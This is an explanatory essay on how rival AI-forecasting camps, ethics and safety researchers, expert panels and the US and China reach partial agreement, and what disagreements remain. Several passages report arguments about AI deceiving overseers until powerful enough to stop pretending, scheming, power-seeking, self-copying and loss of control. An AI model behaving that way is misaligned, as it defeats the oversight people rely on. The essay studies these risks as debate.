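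The method was looser than the adversarial collaborations that Kahneman championed. The group had no arbiter, and nobody had to say in advance what result would change their mind. Authors who can soften or drop any sentence that one of them rejects will always reach agreement, so the number of points doesn't measure how close the groups are. Judging that requires looking at what each point commits its signers to.

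### The eleven points

The first five points are forecasts and the last six are principles for policy. The two groups gave mostly joint reasons for points 7 to 10, so the separate reasons below for those points draw on what each group had written elsewhere.

| | Agreed point | Why the *AI 2027* authors signed | Why Narayanan and Kapoor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | While AI can do only some tasks, people move to others, and the remaining human steps hold research back | This is their own thesis |
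| 2 | Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | They think it will more likely than not arrive within a decade | It would mean that their view had failed or lost its usefulness |
| 3 | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Progress is fast, and some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores on tests don't mean that AI can do the jobs |
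| 4 | AI may still fail at simple chores in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived before then | Rare errors are hard to eliminate, and their median dates are 2030 or later | Rare errors are hard to eliminate, and they don't expect strong AGI any time soon |
| 5 | AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | AI will match the internet and very rapidly surpass every other technology | AI is a general-purpose technology, and such technologies transform society gradually |
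| 6 | Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Other safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Alignment helps, but other safeguards can do much of the work |
| 7 | AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | A misaligned AI could use that power against people, as Agent-4 does | AI is a tool, and people should stay in control of it |
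| 8 | Companies should be open about safety and accept independent audits | Dangerous systems may first appear inside companies, where outsiders can't see them | Better information reduces uncertainty, which they regard as a leading aim of policy |
| 9 | Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Officials could otherwise miss a sudden acceleration | Many defenses depend on institutions other than AI companies |
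| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Use brings benefits and teaches people about the risks | AI's benefits arrive only when people put it to use |
| 11 | A secret, rapid acceleration of AI would be bad | They expect rapid acceleration, and secrecy would prevent others from responding | They expect bottlenecks, but secrecy would obstruct oversight in any case |

Most of the policy points are incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. The two groups share a main reason only for point 4, and only for the part about chores.

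Readers of *AI 2027* might least expect Point 10, on the diffusion of AI. Narayanan reduced the policy advice in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", so his side had an obvious reason to want this point. But the *AI 2027* authors conceded little by agreeing. OpenBrain keeps the most dangerous system in their story to itself, and wider use of AI would give outsiders some experience of what is coming. All the signers added that they weren't recommending "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

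### An agreement with an "if" in it

Points 1 and 2 depend on the essay's definition of strong AGI as systems that match or beat top humans at virtually everything. Both groups could sign because neither point is a forecast of whether such systems will arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor still made a real concession in point 2. They named an outcome that would count against their whole view, which people seldom do in public arguments. The concession was easy to make, though, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. If AI can by definition learn new work at least as well as the best people, workers can't stay ahead of it by switching jobs.

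The two groups agree about the consequences of strong AGI, but they might not agree on whether it had arrived. The statement's condition refers to strong AGI "developed and deployed" in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings. They don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, since it would need feedback from the real world. If OpenBrain were running 300,000 unreleased copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each better at AI research than any human, *AI 2027* would count that as the end of normality. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system that had never done a nurse's or a diplomat's work didn't meet the definition. They have also argued that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even after the fact.

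There is a larger disagreement behind point 1. Both groups accepted that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". In *AI 2027*, however, progress in AI methods is already ten times faster in June 2027, when the best human researchers still contribute judgment about what to study. A footnote adds a substantial exception, which is that the *AI 2027* group holds a "more nuanced view" in which AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. One reader of the essay raised this period, asking whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60% to 70% of the work of AI research by 2027 while people still supplied the creative ideas. The agreed text implies that it would, but the scenario suggests that it might not.

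### "Possible" and "probably"

Point 3 begins with a firm shared belief that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The authors were less confident about a more checkable version, calling it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These include SWE-Bench, which tests software engineering, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult questions. They extended the claim to tests with "AGI" in their names.

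Someone who gives this a 5% chance and someone who gives it a 95% chance can both call it possible. Point 4 uses similar wording in the opposite direction, since none of the authors would be "that surprised" if AI in 2029 couldn't reliably book a flight. AI could pass every test and book every flight, or fail at both, without proving either statement false.

These statements are poor forecasts, but they are useful as admissions because each group gave up an argument that its supporters might have liked to use. Some people read *AI as Normal Technology* as a bet that AI would stop improving, and interest in it surged after GPT-5 disappointed its users. Narayanan and Kapoor called that reaction strange. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. They endorsed that position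 in the joint essay. *AI 2027* accepted that clumsy AI assistants in 2029 would not refute it.

In the essay, both groups also acknowledge a gap between benchmark scores and useful work, but they disagree about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure the underlying skills poorly, so a model that fixes every bug in SWE-Bench may be far from replacing a software engineer. The *AI 2027* authors give more weight to some benchmarks, especially RE-Bench and HCAST, as evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

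The stronger word "probably" appears in the forecast that strong AGI will not arrive before 2029 and that the world in early 2029 will look basically as it did in 2025. (The authors added, with no hedge at all, that AI would not be discovering new science independently, a claim that AI's mathematical results in 2026 have already strained.) The three *AI 2027* authors also disclosed how their median dates for strong AGI had changed since April:

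| | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

The April column shows how fragile the agreement was. Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was then 2028, meaning he thought it at least as likely as not to arrive by the end of that year, so he could not have signed point 4 when *AI 2027* came out. His forecast changed because of events and improvements to his group's model, and the authors didn't credit Narayanan and Kapoor with persuading him.

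"Probably" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Someone with a median forecast of 2030 could consistently give strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor have declined to put probabilities on their predictions, but they might give it a chance of 1% or less. If so, the two groups had a large near-term disagreement that was hidden by the wording. A company deciding whether to prepare for strong AGI by 2029 would act very differently on a 40% chance than on a 1% chance.

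### What the footnotes take back

Several of the Asterisk essay's eight footnotes narrow what the groups appear to agree on in the main text. One concerns the errors that might keep AI from booking a flight in 2029. The *AI 2027* group expects developers to fix these errors, "plausibly within five years, probably within 10 years", while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. The two groups agree about 2029, but their forecasts diverge soon afterward.

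Another footnote qualifies point 7. The heading is a general rule that AI must not make important decisions, but the text beneath it applies only to current AI, which both groups would keep away from control of nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies and government decisions. The footnote adds that the *AI 2027* authors, though more afraid of AI, might favor handing it important decisions in the future, after rigorous proof that it was aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge and to spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. The two groups therefore agree about the systems of 2025, but the heading makes that agreement sound permanent when quoted alone.

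The last footnote repeats an admission that the main text leaves out. In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor granted that their "whole thesis might be wrong" and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. They had denied that self-improvement was a crux for them, and in the strict sense they were right, because it would not by itself reverse their view. But it would lower their confidence, and it is central to the other group's forecast, so it is the closest thing in the essay to a test that both sides recognize.

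Point 11 is valuable partly because, if a company achieved self-improvement in secret, neither group would learn that the test had taken place. But the word "secret" also let both groups condemn concealment without settling whether they would object to an acceleration that a company carried out openly.

### What the text leaves standing

The two groups described their long-term disagreement as wild. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. By the essay's definition, that rules out strong AGI until about 2075, four decades after the latest of the three *AI 2027* median forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect external limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold back self-improving AI, whereas the other three expect an explosion of capabilities that could lead to nanofactories and swarms of solar collectors around the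 sun.

The groups also still disagree about whether safeguards can replace alignment. The AI Futures Project regards safeguards as a way to gain time while AI remains close to human level. It compares relying on them against a hostile superintelligence to relying on a secure web connection against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Point 6 is therefore a good reason for a government to fund research on both safeguards and alignment, but it doesn't establish which matters more.

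The joint statement leaves out two subjects. It gives no probability of human extinction, the question that divides the concerned camp from the skeptical camp, and it doesn't discuss whether anyone should slow AI down. The two groups probably had to avoid the subject of restrictions, at least, to agree on a text. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued at length against government limits on which models companies may release. They also observed that even the measures both sides support, such as audits and transparency, had led to no concrete federal action, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay records.

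The signers ended by promising to keep working together on measurements that could show early which of the two futures was approaching. Half a year later, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposed a way to test AI beyond the usual benchmarks. Narayanan is one of its 18 authors, as are Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who worked on the July workshop or its report. None of the *AI 2027* authors is among them. They can therefore dispute what a result means more easily than if they had helped design the tests, though their absence doesn't make the tests less sound.

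## Agreeing on policies for different reasons

The *AI 2027* authors and their opponents were able to sign six policy principles because they didn't have to agree on the reasons for them. Legal scholars have studied this kind of agreement since the 1990s. In 2021, two researchers proposed it as a way for rival groups concerned about AI to work together. Similar agreements have since appeared in plans to reconcile AI ethics with AI safety, in expert panel reports, and in dealings between the United States and China.

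### Agreement without a shared theory

*Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), asks how courts decide cases when judges disagree about basic values. Sunstein's answer is that they reach incompletely theorized agreements. In the form that interests him most, people agree on an outcome and a modest reason for it, but disagree about the deeper principle or have no view of it. Three people can vote for the same law to protect endangered species, one out of a sense of duty to nature, another out of concern for ecological stability, and a third in the hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

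His fullest example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences that judges had imposed, giving specific reasons wherever it departed from them.

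Agreements like this let busy people reach decisions. They also make defeat easier to accept. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", as Sunstein puts it, because nobody has ruled against their whole philosophy. He doesn't claim that such agreements are always wise. If past judges were ignorant or prejudiced, the commission may have copied their mistakes.

The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with incompatible moral outlooks, such as Kantians and utilitarians, accept the same principles of justice as the basis of their political life, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. Sunstein says that Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particular cases can agree on abstractions, while he himself studies people who disagree about abstractions but agree on cases. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995),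 Sunstein observed that people who get stuck on an abstraction can move to a more particular question.

Applied to AI, Rawls's approach might start with a principle, such as respect for human agency, and work out what it requires. Sunstein's might start with a rule that companies report serious accidents within three days, without settling which principle justifies it.

Abstract agreements can also be incompletely theorized, because people who accept a principle may disagree about what it requires. People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. American legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules must be "reasonable" or "feasible" and leaving others to decide what those words mean. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argued that agreements on abstractions help people write a constitution, while agreements on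 particular practices help them live under it.

### The proposal for AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to researchers who seemed divided between near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and long-term ones, such as AI that threatens humanity's survival. They feared that policymakers would treat a quarreling field as a set of interest groups and stop listening. As a warning, they cited a public dispute over nanotechnology in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which reduced the field to a caricature. As a hopeful example, they cited scientists opposed to anti-ballistic missile systems, who agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. These cases make the concern reasonable, though they are too few to show that unity caused the scientists' success.

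Stix and Maas would set a theoretical disagreement aside when two conditions hold. The disagreement must look unlikely to end soon, and the parties must share an urgent practical problem. They suggested four areas where this might work:

- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
- international regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
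- limits on tools that let the powerful watch people and shape what they think

People could support the same privacy law for very different reasons. Someone concerned with the present may oppose tools that steer people's behavior because companies and governments already use them, while someone concerned with the distant future may fear that one generation will use them to fix its values in place forever.

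### When a case exposes the reasons

One objection is that such an agreement fails as soon as a case depends on the reasons the parties left out. Suppose both groups support a rule that researchers must weigh possible misuse before publishing. A laboratory then proposes to release a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run or modify it. One group welcomes the release because it would weaken a few giant companies. The other opposes it because nobody could recall the model if terrorists used it. Both groups have weighed misuse, as the rule requires, and they still disagree.

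Stix and Maas anticipated this problem, which they called brittleness. Because the parties skip the underlying argument, they may not know where their agreement ends. Stix and Maas also admitted that an early compromise could cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to prefer a better policy. Their proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the deeper disagreement is intractable, which some people would dispute.

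Their main remedy is to agree on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, so that a company knows what to do. They thought a vague promise of "responsible AI development" might be the worst outcome, because it would discourage debate about principles without producing a policy. They accepted that even a good agreement of this kind is a stopgap, and that deeper inquiry has to follow.

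Sunstein's account of judges suggests another reply. He advises them to use the least abstract reason that will decide a case and to become more theoretical only when they must. An agreement that fails in a new case may still have settled many earlier ones.

This reply has merit, but courts have advantages that the AI groups lack. Judges share a body of precedent, and when their reasons conflict, a majority can still decide the case. Nobody has that authority over a coalition of researchers. AI also produces new cases quickly, so a list of named tests could soon be out of date, while a vaguer rule would last longer but settle fewer cases. An agreement between the groups is therefore more likely to last if it also names someone to decide unforeseen cases.

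### Ethics and safety

Most recent proposals of this kind concern AI ethics, where many critics of present harms work, and AI safety, where many researchers in the concerned camp work. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the recent quarrel partly to an open letter from March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures, but other researchers who were also trying to reduce the harms of AI attacked it for drawing attention to speculative dangers.

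Both sides have serious complaints. The ethics side objects that a small, privileged and well-funded group has "hijacked" the conversation and helps companies recruit staff. The safety side replies that its critics often ridicule it instead of arguing. It also fears that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable AI would do little good, because it would leave the risk of catastrophe in place.

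Bristow and colleagues argue that the picture of opposed safety and ethics camps is a stereotype and that many people's views fit neither. But they identify four real differences between the groups. The groups come from different academic cultures, and they disagree about how much developers can do to prevent harm and how likely AI is to escape human control. Their priorities also differ. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who bear the worst burdens now. Values were seldom the root of disagreement among the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied, but they probably matter more between safety and ethics researchers.

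### Four ways of dealing with the split

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways the two fields treat each other. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it often becomes personal and drives newcomers away. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the tension, perhaps by insisting that they only do technical work. This reduces open conflict but leaves the stereotypes in place.

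Compartmentalized coexistence looks friendlier. Both fields attend the same conference but speak on separate panels, and one handles fairness while the other handles alignment. Problems that belong to both may then go unnoticed. In critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor, the two sides identify the differences they can't reconcile and build joint projects where they can, for example by designing an evaluation together.

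Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took "bridging" to mean finding shared problems, rather than connecting communities or reconciling worldviews, and looked for these problems in 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers came from two conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection, 35 organizations and some individual researchers. They used software to group the papers by vocabulary and topic, and also classified the risks and remedies the papers discussed. Ethics papers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, and safety papers on anticipating risks from future capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

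The study gives good evidence that the fields share some problems, but weaker evidence that they could agree on solutions. It used only titles and abstracts, and two researchers can both write "transparency" while wanting different information disclosed. The way the collections were built may also explain some of the overlap, since one of the two ethics conferences has published work on long-term risk, including a 2020 paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone on how the two agendas relate. The study also didn't compare the results of bridging with those of the other three approaches.

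This advice is also in tension with the 2021 proposal. An incompletely theorized agreement sets the deeper dispute aside, so it could be a form of compartmentalized coexistence, whereas Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want people to face that dispute. The two approaches are compatible if the parties write down what they have set aside, so that a later case doesn't take them by surprise.

### Policies that could serve both

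Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, sought common ground because they saw technology companies and investors opposing every kind of regulation while its supporters fought each other. One venture capitalist's manifesto listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". From their research and conversations with advocates, they drew up a list of policies that could satisfy both groups of supporters, "each for their own reasons".

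The policies below are theirs. The reasons and hard questions are illustrations of how the agreement might work and where it might fail.

| Policy | How it could reduce present harms | How it could reduce catastrophic risk | A question that would reopen the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI expertise in government | Regulators can investigate a biased hiring system | Officials can recognize a dangerous new ability | Which specialists should agencies hire first? |
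| Better measurement of AI systems | Researchers can compare error rates between groups of people | Researchers can detect dangerous abilities before release | Which tests should get the money? |
| Independent audits | Auditors can check products that affect people's rights | Auditors can check a company's safeguards | What finding should stop a release? |
| A public system for tracking incidents | Officials can see patterns of wrongful decisions | Officials can see early signs of worse failures | Do near misses inside a laboratory count? |
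| Disclosure by developers | The public can learn what data a company used | Governments can learn the results of internal tests | Should a company publish details that might help an attacker? |
| Clear liability | Injured people can obtain compensation | Companies have a reason to avoid large risks | What use is liability for a disaster that no company could pay for? |

Arnold and Toner had no survey showing how many people on each side would accept the list. They also noted that it was not a complete program and that none of it would necessarily be easy. Still, every item is concrete enough to meet Stix and Maas's standard, and most would produce information that both sides could use even while they disagreed about what it meant.

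### The fear of absorption

Some people in AI ethics have reason to distrust this cooperation. Many of them think the safety side is richer, better organized and more influential in government, though some safety researchers dispute that. If they are right, a joint program will tend to adopt the safety side's priorities, and the ethics side will lend it credibility while its own demands are delayed. The program may also keep only the ethical problems that engineers can treat as technical faults, and drop the claim that unequal power causes those faults.

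Incident reporting shows how this could happen. It was on Arnold and Toner's list in 2024, and *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that California's SB 53 now requires it. But the article's examples of reportable incidents, stolen model weights and loss of control, are mainly the safety side's concerns. Reports about them would do little for someone a biased system had rejected for a job.

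Influence can also run the other way. Safety research now covers problems such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage vulnerable people to harm themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry about co-optation too, but they associate it with compartmentalized coexistence, where one group can borrow another's language without changing its methods. Critical bridging should make this harder, since the parties state their differences openly. Whether it does depends on who controls the agenda and the budget. The best evidence would be a record of which side's demands were funded and enforced after a joint campaign.

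### RAND's search for shared prerequisites

In March 2026 Predd and colleagues tried to find common ground among rival strategies for AGI at a much more abstract level. Their two prerequisites were meaningful human agency and a stable global security architecture. The editors at Fudan University who introduced a Chinese translation of the text emphasized agency and optionality (keeping future choices open). The editors were struck by the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid a future that forecloses "their capacity for self-determination".

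These prerequisites would have to accommodate very different strategies. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND newsletter, discusses "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a co-author. Under this strategy, the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter a state from trying to gain dominance through superintelligence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make itself more resilient, avoid strategic disaster, and preserve its long-term options whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

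Supporters of both strategies could endorse Predd's prerequisites. The first group could argue that the threat of sabotage keeps the world stable, while the second could argue that such threats invite war. MIRI could argue that only a halt preserves human agency, and an accelerationist could argue that losing to China would destroy it. The prerequisites are therefore closer to the constitutional type of agreement, in which people accept a principle and leave others to decide what it means. Such an agreement can be a useful start if an institution exists to interpret it, but AGI strategy has no such institution. For now, the prerequisites are most useful as questions that every strategist should have to answer.

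### How panels produce a consensus

Expert panels try to identify some of the policies that people can support for different reasons. Organizers invite members, someone writes a draft, the members comment on it, and the organizers publish the points that remain. The range of views among the members limits how informative the result is. If all the members already share a view, their consensus shows little about whether an opponent could accept it.

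The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organized by the Safe AI Forum, bring together leading scientists from China and the West. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares them to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. The participants he names include Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The first dialogue took place in England in 2023, and later ones took place in Beijing and Venice.

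The Venice statement calls for an international body through which states would adopt minimum safety measures, including registration of models. Developers would have to show their governments that a system won't cross red lines, such as copying itself autonomously or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. For the most advanced systems, developers would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the probability of harm is low. Independent funds for safety research would eventually grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development.

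These scientists agreed across a geopolitical divide. But the people Gardels names are not known as skeptics about catastrophic risk, and the statement takes that risk as its starting point. He calls the group "disinterested", but he is not a neutral judge, because he co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting. He doesn't explain how the organizers chose members or handled dissent.

The Singapore process was larger and more open about its methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) combines proposals from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, with other recent lists of research priorities. The draft went to a steering committee and all the conference participants, and went through several rounds of revision in response to written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the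 conference in May 2026, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They contributed as individuals, so the text doesn't bind their employers.

The Singapore Consensus avoids many disputes by leaving policy research out of scope. A person who wants to halt AI and one who wants to accelerate it can both support research on better tests. The paper's account of its process mentions feedback but no vote or dissenting opinions, so readers can't tell which priorities were controversial.

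The contributors vary in nationality and employer. They include Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Max Tegmark, who argued at the Munk Debate that AI poses an existential threat. They don't include LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against him there, or Narayanan, Kapoor or Pinker. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang, who had all met in Venice, also sat on the Singapore steering committee, so the two texts are not independent evidence of what scientists think. The summary for policymakers covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control, among other subjects, but discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers are not among its seven headings.

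The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace came closest to bringing real opponents together. In April 2024 it invited people with different views on "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, to several days of structured discussion in Bellagio, Italy. The 18 participants signed the resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024). They included Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, which keeps its weights private; Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models; and Helen Toner, who co-wrote the list of shared policies later that year.

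The group agreed on seven points, including that open and closed models would coexist, that the known harms of most open releases so far had not exceeded their apparent benefits, and that some future models might need tighter control. They listed what they couldn't settle as 17 open questions. One was whether better tests would ever show how close a model was to a danger zone. Some people in the wider debate hoped so, while others expected people to keep disputing where the zone was. Printing these questions is the best treatment of dissent in the three projects because it shows readers where the agreement stops.

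| | International Dialogues, Venice | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Carnegie group, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main divide among members | China and the West | Countries, companies and governments | Supporters and critics of open release |
| What they agreed on | Detailed demands on states and companies | Priorities for technical research | Seven general points |
| Treatment of dissent | Unexplained | Rounds of comments; policy left out | 17 open questions |
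| Were real opponents present? | Across the geopolitical divide; no prominent skeptic named | Across countries and companies; leading skeptics absent | Yes, on open models |

The group with the most similar views on risk made the most specific demands. The more varied groups made general points or avoided policy. Three groups are too few to establish a rule, but organizers have to choose between a more varied group and more specific demands, since each additional opponent makes agreement more informative and harder to reach.

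Even a fair panel's agreement can quickly become outdated. In 2024 Bateman and colleagues had no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have. By July 2026 Casper and Mindermann reported that open models were implicated in many misuse incidents and were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Bateman and colleagues rejected a simple choice between open and closed, and so does *Beyond the Binary* (2026). But they accepted a wide range of release strategies for the models of the time, while *Beyond the Binary* would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers can control the risks. Readers therefore can't tell from a text's rejection of the "binary" who it thinks should bear the burden of proof.

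### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agree on more than their rivalry suggests. GCSP identifies four dangers that recur in government documents around the world: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

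Domestic policies in China and the US have similarities too. A Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more. In June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab and the organization Concordia published a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release.

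This is weaker evidence of agreement between governments than it first appears. The Shanghai framework comes from a laboratory, the American bill is only a discussion draft, and the US reporting laws that GCSP cites are state laws from California and New York. The article also draws heavily on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, which advocates an international compact on these dangers. Bessent's announcement is the most direct evidence, but it described only a plan.

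None of these measures requires either country to slow down. The American scheme is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing, and both countries could test every model while building the next one as fast as possible. Keeping AI from terrorists also doesn't weaken either government's position relative to the other. A slowdown would weaken a country's position if its rival cheated, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that a great power might even go to war if it believed its rival was close to superintelligence.

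Their agreement is also weakest on loss of control, the danger that matters most to the case for slowing down. GCSP calls it the most debated of the four risks and the hardest to define, and two governments can both list it among their concerns without agreeing that it is likely. Governments can respond to the other three risks with security measures and limits on access, but those measures would not be enough if nobody could control the next generation of AI.

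Shared fear might still lead to more cooperation. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modeled the competition as a series of games and found that accumulating existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, or preventing dangerous AI from spreading. There is similar reason to avoid fatalism in a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Participants disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, but several thought the case for early planning grew stronger as forecasts shortened, and panelists cautioned against treating competition with China as a simple race.

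The planned protocol would be hard to apply if a company in either country wanted to publish the weights of a model powerful enough to alarm both governments. To keep the model from terrorists, the governments would have to keep it from everyone else who wanted to download it, including the businesses and researchers they want to help.

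## The disagreements that remain

Two governments can agree to keep dangerous models from terrorists without deciding whether AI itself will ever turn against people. Informed opponents still disagree about that question after long and fair exchanges. They also disagree about which evidence to trust, whether probabilities of extinction should guide policy, and whether governments should slow AI down or help society withstand it.

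### Would AI's goals conflict with human survival?

The concerned camp's oldest argument is instrumental convergence, which underlies MIRI's claim that a superintelligence would seek resources and control whatever its goals. According to this argument, more power would help an AI whether it wanted to make paperclips or cure cancer, and people would eventually be in its way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the argument to work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom and to the recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

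Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts more weight on how companies will build such a system. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that a race to superintelligence would most likely end in loss of control. Each version of Claude would build the next, faster each time. People would have to trust each version to align its successor, and he thinks current models already fail at the first step. A later model could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending.

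In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that models may become less aligned as they improve, because they will act more independently, scheme more coherently, and have options that never came up in training. On this view, good behavior from today's models is weak reassurance about later ones.

Philosophers have challenged the step from "power is useful" to "AI will seize it". More money would help most people with most of their plans, for example, but few of them rob banks to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish one.

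Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fleet of ships gives power to someone who wants to move cargo but would be a burden to someone who wants to study stars. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

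*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to the picture of an AI with one overriding goal. It argues that a truly intelligent agent would be flexible and opportunistic, and that today's models learn from texts that express many different human values. The concerned camp can reply that a system may know human values thoroughly without sharing them.

This dispute is narrower than it appears, because Tarsney's exception ties the question about goals to one about power. Yann LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody gains a lasting advantage. If he is right, no AI will be in the position where Tarsney finds the argument most predictive. Kokotajlo fears that the first company to automate AI research will pull far ahead of everyone else. LeCun and Kokotajlo could both accept Tarsney's analysis and still disagree about extinction.

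### Long arguments and the record of slow change

The forecasters in the 2023 experiment disagreed about how to reason about events without precedent. The skeptics' best argument is that a conclusion that depends on many steps can be doubtful even when each step is probably right. If it needs six independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is only 53%.

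For example, in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, Roman Yampolskiy's case that nobody can control superintelligence forever is a single nested argument, while LeCun has three parallel arguments for his reassuring conclusion. If three independent arguments each had an even chance of being sound, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one was.

But LeCun's reasons may not be independent. He and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and the study traces four of their other disagreements to that one. If abilities arrive suddenly, several of LeCun's reasons could fail at once. Optimists also rely on long arguments. Across the podcast, optimistic conclusions rested on 5.47 premises on average and pessimistic ones on 5.85.

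Skeptics can also treat a startling conclusion as evidence that a premise is wrong. Kokotajlo argues that once machines can do nearly all work and build more machines, the workforce could double every year. He expects governments would then want to limit economic growth, perhaps to one doubling a year. At today's growth rate of 3% or 4%, the world economy takes about 20 years to double. Someone who knows how rarely anything grows as fast as Kokotajlo predicts may reasonably conclude that a step in the argument is wrong, even without knowing which one.

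The best reply to arguments from history is that people did the work in every economy on record, so we can't learn from history what happens when they no longer have to. Alexander calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" and admits that everyone who wants an exception thinks theirs is justified. He still wants one for AI, but says he is "wrong about everything" if AI is merely on track for a few clever innovations in the 2040s.

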